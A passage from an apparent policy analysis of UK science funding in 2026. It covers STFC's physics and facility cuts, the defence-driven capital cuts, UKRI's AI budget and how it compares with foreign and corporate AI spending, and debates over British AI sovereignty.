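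- **LHCb.** STFC withdrew about £49 million from an upgrade to this experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. LHCb studies particles that contain a bottom quark, and Britain has long been one of its leaders. A briefing from the experiment's management warned that it might have to end early, without collecting 80% of the data it had planned.
- **The Electron-Ion Collider.** Britain will no longer contribute £58.8 million to this American accelerator, which is designed to study the inside of protons and atomic nuclei.
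- **e-MERLIN.** UKRI will stop paying £2.8 million a year for this network of seven radio telescopes in 2028. The network is the only source of research funding for the Lovell Telescope at Jodrell Bank, near Manchester, which has been running since 1957.

A fall of £6 million a year leads to the loss of two projects worth £108 million because large projects spread their costs over many years and the costs of the work that STFC is keeping will rise. Michele Dougherty, STFC's executive chair, also said the aim was to protect funding for postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, so more of the savings must come from projects.

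STFC's other main expense is large shared machines. Li (2026) reported in *英国物理科研设施面临关闭风险*, citing another *Nature* story, that STFC's sites have to close a gap of £42 million a year. Of this, £28 million comes from a 15% cut by 2030 to three facilities: the Diamond synchrotron (which produces intense X-rays), the ISIS neutron source and the Central Laser Facility. The other £14 million comes from an 8% cut to national laboratories and research campuses. Boulby, an underground laboratory used for work such as dark matter searches, loses 40% of its annual funding.

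STFC wants the facilities to earn more from companies. It will check their progress in 2027 and 2028, and if they miss their targets it will close at least one of the three. The timetable looks very tight. The Laue-Langevin Institute in France, which sells time on its neutron beams and makes medical isotopes, gets about 5% of its income from industry, and the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland gets about 7%. Mark Johnson, who manages partnerships at the French institute, thought such income would take at least three to five years to cover a large gap.

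Chemists and biologists use these machines too, and the Royal Society of Chemistry said in June that it had joined other scientific bodies in voicing concern (*Funding changes could impact UK science infrastructure*). Cuts at Diamond could also affect AI research, because OpenBind, the drug-binding project, relies on its X-rays. They could slow the production of data that the government's drug discovery mission needs.

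### The reaction

The Institute of Physics called the cuts "ruinous" (Banks, *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts*, 30 July 2026). Jodrell Bank had already warned that it might have to close (Times Higher Education, *Jodrell Bank loses funding as STFC details physics cuts*, 2026). The astronaut Tim Peake and the poet laureate, Simon Armitage, signed an open letter defending Jodrell Bank. The Liverpool mayor, Steve Rotheram, an ally of the prime minister, asked for a reversal before the October Budget, and in November the Nobel laureates David Politzer and Giorgio Parisi condemned the withdrawal from LHCb (Times Higher Education, *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI's Cern funding withdrawal*, 2026).

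Tara Shears, a physicist at the University of Liverpool, argued against the cuts on economic grounds, saying that cutting physics would reduce both the supply of technically trained people to industry and the new technology that comes from fundamental research. Her argument is plausible, and AI companies do hire a lot of physicists, but it doesn't show that a pound spent on LHCb trains more people than a pound spent on AI doctorates.

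Nobody seems to have tested the claim. Prospect, a union whose members include STFC staff, wants a full economic impact assessment. Its general secretary, Mike Clancy, said it "beggars belief" that the cuts were going ahead without a serious one. *Trade union has “lost confidence” in UKRI chief executive* (Salmon, 2026) reports that in late November he told Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, that the union had "lost confidence" in him. An assessment would be useful even if it supported UKRI, because closing a facility is hard to undo once the experts leave and other countries take over the experiments.

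### Did the rise in AI funding cause the physics cuts?

No published evidence shows that UKRI moved money from physics to AI. STFC says it is making cuts because it expects its costs to rise and has to reach a sustainable financial position. This is believable, because accelerators use a lot of electricity and Britain pays for international projects in foreign currencies. STFC would have faced these costs even if UKRI had never written an AI strategy.

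But UKRI's overall budget was growing, so cost pressures alone can't explain the cuts. The budget rose by 4.6% in 2026-27, faster than inflation, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade* (2025). UKRI could have used some of the increase to cover STFC's costs, but it kept STFC's funding roughly flat and put most of the new money into AI, quantum technologies, support for companies and other government priorities.

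Given the amounts, this looks more like a choice than a necessity. The £42 million gap at the facilities and the £6 million reduction in physics research total £48 million a year, or 17% of the increase in AI's annual budget. If that £48 million came out of the increase, AI's budget would still nearly double by 2029-30, to £476 million instead of £524 million. The £2.8 million for e-MERLIN is 1% of the increase.

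Physicists could just as fairly blame the growth of other budget lines, however. Quantum technologies gain £95 million a year from bucket three alone, and training gains £101 million. STFC also might not have received the money even if the AI budget had grown more slowly, because ministers had approved the division between buckets and wanted more spent on their own priorities.

The link to AI is therefore opportunity cost. UKRI made both decisions in the same budget and put AI's growth ahead of STFC's stability. An internal paper comparing the two would be stronger evidence, but neither UKRI nor the government has published one. The choice could be right, but UKRI should defend it openly, and mentioning only STFC's rising costs leaves out the decision not to cover them.

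### Two cuts to pay for defence

The Starmer government published its Defence Investment Plan on 30 June 2026, with an extra £15 billion for the armed forces over four years. In *Defence Investment Plan*, his statement to Parliament as defence secretary, Jarvis said all departments had to give up 1% of their capital budgets from this year to help pay for it. The government's accounts count research and development as capital spending, along with buildings and equipment, so UKRI's grants could be cut.

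The first cut raises £4 billion over four years, or about £1 billion a year according to the accountancy body ICAEW (*Chart of the week*). It left part of the plan unfunded, and Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, postponed decisions on another £4.7 billion until the autumn (UK Defence Journal, *Treasury sets out how defence boost is to be funded*).

Her successor, John Healey, made those decisions in the Budget of 28 October. He cut departments' capital budgets by a further 1% for the three years from 2027-28, which raises £3 billion of the £4.7 billion. Healey had been defence secretary until June and refused to support an earlier version of the plan.

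Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, an analysis for Research Agenda, writes that the effect on BIST, UKRI's parent department, is likely to be around £1 billion. BIST has about £62 billion of capital over the four years, 1% of which is £620 million. Another 1% of the last three years' budget is a little under £500 million.

UKRI is the largest item in BIST's capital budget. If BIST spread the cut evenly, UKRI would lose 1% of its £9.2 billion for 2026-27 and 2% of its £29.4 billion for the following three years, or about £680 million in total. That averages £170 million a year, about 3.5 times the £48 million a year that STFC has to save.

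Ministers and officials have said little about how the cut will be distributed. In mid-October the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told MPs that part of the defence money had to come from the former science department's budget. A week later Alexandra Jones, a director general at BIST, told the Commons science committee that the department was still working through the details (Salmon). When UKRI launched its voluntary exit scheme, it said that the government's £86 billion commitment to research "has not changed". That may be true of the commitment, which covers all departments, but it offers little reassurance when every department has to find savings from the budgets that pay for research.

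Alicia Greated, executive director of CaSE, warned that departments might see research as more expendable than major infrastructure, and asked for oversight so that research "doesn’t become a sacrificial lamb" (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK budget 2026* (2026)). Her concern is reasonable, because cancelling a funding competition before it opens costs nothing and few people notice, whereas stopping work on a half-built road wastes what the government has already spent.

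By early December neither BIST nor UKRI appeared to have published revised figures. UKRI has updated its budget page to name BIST as its parent department, but the page still gives the original £38.6 billion. Coe expects the details may not emerge until next year's Spending Review.

### What the cuts could cost AI

If BIST and UKRI both spread the cuts evenly, the AI line would lose 1% of its first-year budget and 2% of the rest:

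(1% × £244 million) + (2% × £1,342 million) ≈ £29 million

This is an illustration, since no one has announced such a cut. The cut would be less than 2% of the AI budget line, and about as much as SOFAIR or BOLD can receive over six years. UKRI could absorb it by delaying a few competitions.

AI's share of the cut could be much larger if the cut were uneven. For example, if ministers protected curiosity-driven research and UKRI had to take the whole £680 million from the other three buckets, AI's share would rise to nearly £50 million.

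AI is also unusually easy to cut, because most of its money is in later years and UKRI has not yet promised it to anyone. If UKRI delayed each planned increase by a year, the annual AI budget would be £244 million, £244 million, £363 million and £455 million. That would save £280 million, about two-fifths of UKRI's share of the defence cuts, without cancelling any grants. Annual spending on AI would still grow, so the cut would be easy to present as a change of timing.

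However, the Burnham government has made AI a priority, and the same Budget gave more money to the AI Security Institute. UKRI could also protect AI by spreading its £29 million share of the cuts over the rest of the organisation, which would take less than 0.1% from other budgets. AI will probably face a small cut or none in 2026-27, with the main risk in the last two years. Andrew Morris, president of the Academy of Medical Sciences, expects next year's Spending Review to be tight.

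### "UKRI big bets"

The government also wants to change where UKRI spends its money. On 9 October Andy Burnham committed £1 billion through UKRI over four years to innovation clusters, places where universities, companies and skilled workers in one industry are close together. The clusters must be in the Industrial Strategy's sectors, according to *Prime Minister to hand regions innovation funding to build world-leading industries* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The government called the investments "UKRI big bets" in the Budget.

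This £1 billion comes out of UKRI's existing budget and is separate from the roughly £1 billion that BIST may lose to defence. Chris McDonald, the science minister, told MPs that it would come from a "reprioritisation of activity within UKRI", and "clearly" not from curiosity-driven research. It would therefore have to come mainly from buckets two and three, which contain the whole AI budget.

These two buckets have £15.7 billion over the four years, about a tenth of it for AI. If every budget line contributed in proportion, about £100 million of AI money would go to the chosen clusters. UKRI could still spend this money on AI, but it would have less freedom over where.

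The effect of this depends on what UKRI counts. At its mildest, it would relabel spending that was going to these places anyway. Grants to SOFAIR and BOLD, for example, already go largely to London, Oxford and Cambridge. Coe assumes that UKRI will "rebadge and refine" its existing priority programmes and Innovate UK's spending to fit the new description.

A stricter version could change who wins funding. If UKRI limited a £20 million competition on AI for manufacturing to three clusters, an excellent team elsewhere could not apply. This would be a bad rule for research on new AI methods, since a better training algorithm is equally useful wherever someone invents it. The rule makes more sense for adoption. A testbed for AI in chemical plants should be near several plants, so that engineers can visit it and companies can share the staff who learn to run it.

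Coe also took the name as a hint of a greater appetite for risk and of the "fewer, longer awards" that McDonald favours. AI could benefit from that approach. UKRI's £5 million competition for AI in science has a one-year limit, which makes it nearly the opposite of a big bet. The same £5 million could pay for two teams for five years at £500,000 a year each, though more would depend on UKRI choosing the right teams.

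The government has not settled what counts as a cluster. Burnham wants a "globally significant cluster in every region and nation", each with a globally significant company, according to Research Agenda's *Burnham sets "national goal" to be the world's leading innovation nation* (2026). But McDonald told MPs that some places would find their cluster was less significant than they thought, and that areas with mayors would not get priority. Both aims are hard to meet with £1 billion. Split equally among the UK's 12 regions and nations, it gives each about £21 million a year to cover eight sectors.

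UKRI will manage the £1 billion centrally, in collaboration with local areas, so Charlotte Deane and the other programme owners should still help decide how it is spent. The Local Innovation Partnerships Fund, which is separate, will pass to mayors. In November McDonald hinted at further devolution (*Science minister hints at further devolution of R&D funding*, Times Higher Education, 2026). If that included AI money, it would partly undo the single AI programme that UKRI set up this year.

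## How the UK effort compares with other AI spending

UKRI's AI budget averages £396 million a year, or about £5.70 for each person in the UK. This is a fairly generous research budget for a country of Britain's size, but it is tiny compared with what companies spend. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in February 2026 that it expected capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year. At that rate, Alphabet spends the equivalent of UKRI's four-year AI budget in a little over four days.

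### Public funding in other countries

No two governments count AI research in the same way, so each figure needs some explanation.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is the closest American equivalent to UKRI's research councils. The Trump administration requested about $655 million for the NSF's AI work in the 2026 fiscal year, while proposing to cut the agency's total budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut. The AI request was mainly for university research and training, and excludes AI funding from the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health.

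The European Commission says it invests €1 billion a year in AI through Horizon Europe, its research programme, and Digital Europe, which pays for computing and adoption. This excludes member states' budgets. In October 2025 the Commission said it wanted to double Horizon Europe's AI spending to more than €3 billion a year, so it must already be spending over €1.5 billion on a broader definition. Britain pays to take part in Horizon Europe, and British researchers can compete for much of this money.

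Germany's research ministry announced in 2023 that it would spend nearly €1 billion on AI over two years, including funding for university laboratories, data centres and datasets. The figure excludes spending by the German states, which pay most of the running costs of universities.

Canada's 2021 budget gave the country's national AI strategy C$444 million over ten years, mostly for researchers, three AI institutes and commercialisation. That sum excludes ordinary research council grants.

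The table uses exchange rates of $1.34, €1.15 and C$1.85 to the pound.

| Funder | £ million a year | Per head | Per £1,000 of economic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI, whole AI line (2026-30 average) | 396 | £5.70 | 13p |
| UKRI, bucket two only | 283 | £4.10 | 9p |
| German research ministry (2023 plan) | 435 | £5.20 | 11p |
| European Commission | 870 | £1.90 | 6p |
| US National Science Foundation (2026 request) | 490 | £1.40 | 2p |
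| Canadian AI strategy | 24 | £0.60 | 1p |

UKRI ranks first in this spending comparison only because its AI budget line includes £452 million for companies. Counting only bucket two, which excludes that money, UKRI falls behind Germany. Even the full budget line amounts to just £3.50 per person in the UK in 2026-27.

The table also understates the US effort. Federal agencies together would have to spend about $2.6 billion a year to match UKRI's £5.70 per person. Tallies of their AI research spending have ranged from roughly $2 billion to $3 billion a year, depending on what they include, so the two countries may be about level per person. The US total is still four to six times UKRI's annual budget.

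Canada's low figure is also misleading because it leaves out the C$2 billion over five years that the 2024 budget added for AI computing, about £5.20 a head each year. The expansion of Britain's AI Research Resource, also outside the AI line, comes to about £3. The two governments have divided their money differently between research and computing, so comparing research budgets alone would miss most of Canada's AI spending.

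### What companies buy with their money

Alphabet's capital spending was about $91 billion in 2025. Most of it went to buildings, chips and power equipment rather than research. Alphabet uses these to run its search engine, serve its AI products and rent computing to other firms, and expects to recover this money from customers eventually.

OpenAI is a better comparison because it reports research separately. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company had spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year. UKRI's £1.6 billion would have covered about two months of that spending, and the leading companies have grown a lot since.

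AI companies spend even their research budgets largely on computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than on the final training of released models. UKRI spends a much larger share of its money on people. If a university researcher costs £130,000 a year, including overheads, £400 million would employ about 3,000 of them for a year, a big addition to British science. At the server prices universities pay, the same sum would buy about 13,000 leading AI chips, a modest order for a cloud company, and would not cover the building or the electricity.

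A company also has to earn a return, so it will usually keep a valuable training method secret. It has little reason to pay for a doctoral student who will work for a competitor, or for a trial that might show a hospital should not buy its product. UKRI can reasonably fund these things because the benefits go to other people. An extra £400 million a year would double UKRI's AI budget but raise Alphabet's capital spending by only 0.3%. Public money can therefore matter a good deal in areas where companies aren't spending, but hardly at all where they are.

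Some of the private money is coming to Britain. In June, AMD pledged £2 billion for AI in the UK and the cloud company Nebius pledged £1.7 billion, Dina (2026) reported in *AMD, Nebius and Starmer pour billions into UK AI at LTW*. Together, the pledges are more than twice UKRI's £1.6 billion AI budget, though a pledge is easier to withdraw than a grant. The British chip designer Fractile, which raised £165 million in May, announced another round of more than £500 million in November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). That round was larger than UKRI's average annual budget for AI.

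### Britain's other AI funds

Fractile's investors included the Sovereign AI Fund, which the government set up to buy shares in British AI start-ups. The fund has £500 million and normally invests between £1 million and £10 million in a company. It can also offer fast-track visas and up to a million chip-hours on national supercomputers. In October the Treasury added £60 million, which will partly pay for the fund to enter a new field.

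The fund's staff also run a £180 million procurement programme, in which the government pays small companies to develop something it needs and lets them keep the intellectual property. The first two contracts went to Arondite (£3.1 million) and Doubleword (£2 million) on 2 December (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). Together they account for less than 3% of the programme's budget.

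News coverage has also referred to a £1.1 billion "AI sovereignty plan". SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* reports that £750 million of it is for a national supercomputer and British chip capabilities. The total and the main item both match the AI Hardware Plan of June 2026, so this appears to be the same plan under another name, in which case adding the two together would count the same money twice.

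ARIA, a public research funder separate from UKRI, backs high-risk work in all subjects. Its annual budget will rise from £220 million to £400 million by 2029-30, Times Higher Education reported. UKRI plans to spend £524 million on AI alone in 2029-30. ARIA's AI work includes automated scientists and a laboratory for testing chips, but it has no single AI budget to compare with UKRI's.

| Fund | Money | What it mainly pays for | Where it overlaps with UKRI |
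|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI's AI line | £1,584 million over four years | Research, trials and support for companies | |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million, plus £60 million | Shares in start-ups | Innovate UK's grants and loans |
| Sovereign AI procurement | £180 million | New products for the state | Testbeds and adoption |
| AI Hardware Plan | £1.1 billion, partly private | A supercomputer and chip companies | UKRI helps design one programme |
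| ARIA | £220 million a year, rising to £400 million | High-risk research in any field | Fundamental AI and AI for science |

Adding up the second column would count some money twice, because the Hardware Plan includes both ARIA's chip laboratory and the programme that UKRI is helping to design.

The Sovereign AI Fund's priorities overlap heavily with UKRI's. One of the fund's five priorities is new model designs that "don't require hyperscaler budgets", meaning the budgets of the biggest cloud companies. SOFAIR and BOLD have nearly the same aim. The fund's other priorities include scientific discovery and assurance, which are also UKRI priority areas. The overlap need not be wasteful, because a grant can pay for an idea that is too early for any investor, and the fund can buy shares if the researchers start a company. But this works only if someone at UKRI knows what the fund is looking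 for, and the two answer to different parts of government.

They also compete directly for computing time. If eight start-ups each used the million chip-hours the fund can offer, they would use as much as UKRI's latest large-project round offered to all applicants combined.

### The Council for Science and Technology's warning

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and Cabinet, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in July 2026, in a letter made public on 19 October. The council warned that without urgent action "the UK risks becoming a high-value AI customer" instead of a country able to shape the technology (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*).

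The council does not want Britain to make everything itself. It defines sovereignty as having enough influence over how AI is developed and used to meet national goals, gain economic and public value from it, and cope under pressure (EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026)). It made four recommendations:

1. Map the country's AI infrastructure and capabilities, then decide where Britain needs its own and where dependence is acceptable.
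2. Put one official in charge of coordinating investment decisions.
3. Strengthen skills, research, public trust and access to data.
4. Test British models in public services, including healthcare and national security, while keeping access to the best foreign ones.

For the trials, the council suggested setting aside national supercomputing time and considering an open-source British model that the Alan Turing Institute has proposed.

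UKRI's strategy mostly serves the third recommendation and does little for the first. UKRI chose its five technologies for Britain's strength and potential, which is close to one of the council's tests, but it didn't consider which technologies Britain would suffer most from losing if a foreign supplier withdrew them. Edge computing might matter a lot here, because a device that runs a model locally keeps working when a foreign supplier changes its terms.

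The second recommendation is probably the most urgent. Charlotte Deane can coordinate AI spending within UKRI, but she has no authority over the Sovereign AI Fund or ARIA. The trade body UKAI similarly complained in October that the government's approach was too fragmented (Woollacott (2026), in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). The council asked for a sovereignty plan a month after ministers published the Hardware Plan, so it evidently did not think a supercomputer and support for chip companies amounted to one.

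The UK can still benefit from AI as a high-value customer. Koopman reported from the Budget that the Treasury, using OECD estimates, thinks AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. Even 0.4 points would be worth about £12 billion in the first year, 30 times UKRI's average annual AI budget. A law firm in Leeds, for example, can get much of that benefit from an American model, but it is exposed if the supplier raises the price or cuts off the service.

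### Does research funding reduce dependence?

The second of those risks has already occurred. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, as Lawfare described in an October analysis. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) concludes that Britain cannot rely on its allies and has to fix funding for start-ups and build more of the technology itself. MPs gave a similar warning about allies.

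A second model, a computer in Britain to run it on, and software to switch between models would have helped a British user during those weeks, whereas no research grant could have. This is the best argument for putting computing power and procurement first, and the government's two new contracts fit it well. Arondite is building a system that lets the armed forces change AI models without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword will give the government access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on computers in Britain. Both companies can make the state less dependent on any one supplier without inventing a model.

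In September a group of companies called for at least £20 billion over five years in public investment, purchase guarantees and co-investment to build sovereign AI, mainly for computing, power and data centres (Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). That is £4 billion a year, ten times UKRI's annual AI budget, though the purchase guarantees might never cost their full value. The signatories include BT, PA Consulting and the AI company Cosine, and many of the signatories could expect to win some of the work. Some have foreign parent companies, including Hewlett Packard Enterprise (American), Leonardo (Italian), Telefónica Tech (Spanish) and Sopra Steria (French).

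Capital also matters here because growing companies go where they can raise it. Ministers presented Fractile as a gain for British control over technology, but its new investors include CapitalG, which Alphabet owns. The state's own stake gives it some say, but probably not enough to decide where Fractile's chips are made or who gets them first.

Public purchasing might do more to keep such companies in the UK. In June ministers planned "strategic purchases" of chips from British firms, partly to stop them leaving for the United States (Stan, 2026, *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms*). A large order gives a young company revenue without requiring it to sell shares.

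Spending on computers does not by itself remove dependence on foreign suppliers. A data centre in Britain that runs an American model on American chips is safer from some disruptions, such as a cut in cloud access, but its owner still needs the suppliers for new chips and models. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that domestic hosting and open-weight models could give a business "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty" as long as foreign companies controlled the most capable models. Magimay's employer signed the £20 billion letter, but this is still a good argument against spending the money only on buildings.

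Research has a slower effect, mostly through the people it trains. Somebody has to judge whether an open model is good enough for a hospital, adapt it to NHS records, and notice when it fails. A country without people who can do this has to rely on its supplier's claims. For example, researchers from UCL and Oxford founded Doubleword, whose earlier work tripled the efficiency of running models on Isambard-AI. Public research money probably helped train the founders, a public computer let them test their idea, and a public contract has now given them a customer, though it is hard to say which mattered most.

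Research could also make scale matter less if SOFAIR or BOLD succeeds, but it would be unwise to plan on that.

The Council for Science and Technology's *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry* took the same view of chips, recommending training more designers alongside changes to finance and infrastructure. It said the market was likely "a once-in-20-years opportunity". The measures depend on each other because designers need money for prototypes and venture funds need designers to invest in.

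If the aim is to get through another sudden withdrawal in 2027, the next £100 million should go on computing and contracts, because UKRI's doctoral students won't have finished by then. The case for research is much stronger for the 2030s, because training an experienced research team takes longer than the year Britain needs to buy chips. UKRI could cheaply improve its own contribution by asking, for each large project it funds, which foreign product the result might replace or help British users leave. Many good projects would do neither, and UKRI should fund them anyway, but it would then know how much of its AI budget addresses dependence.
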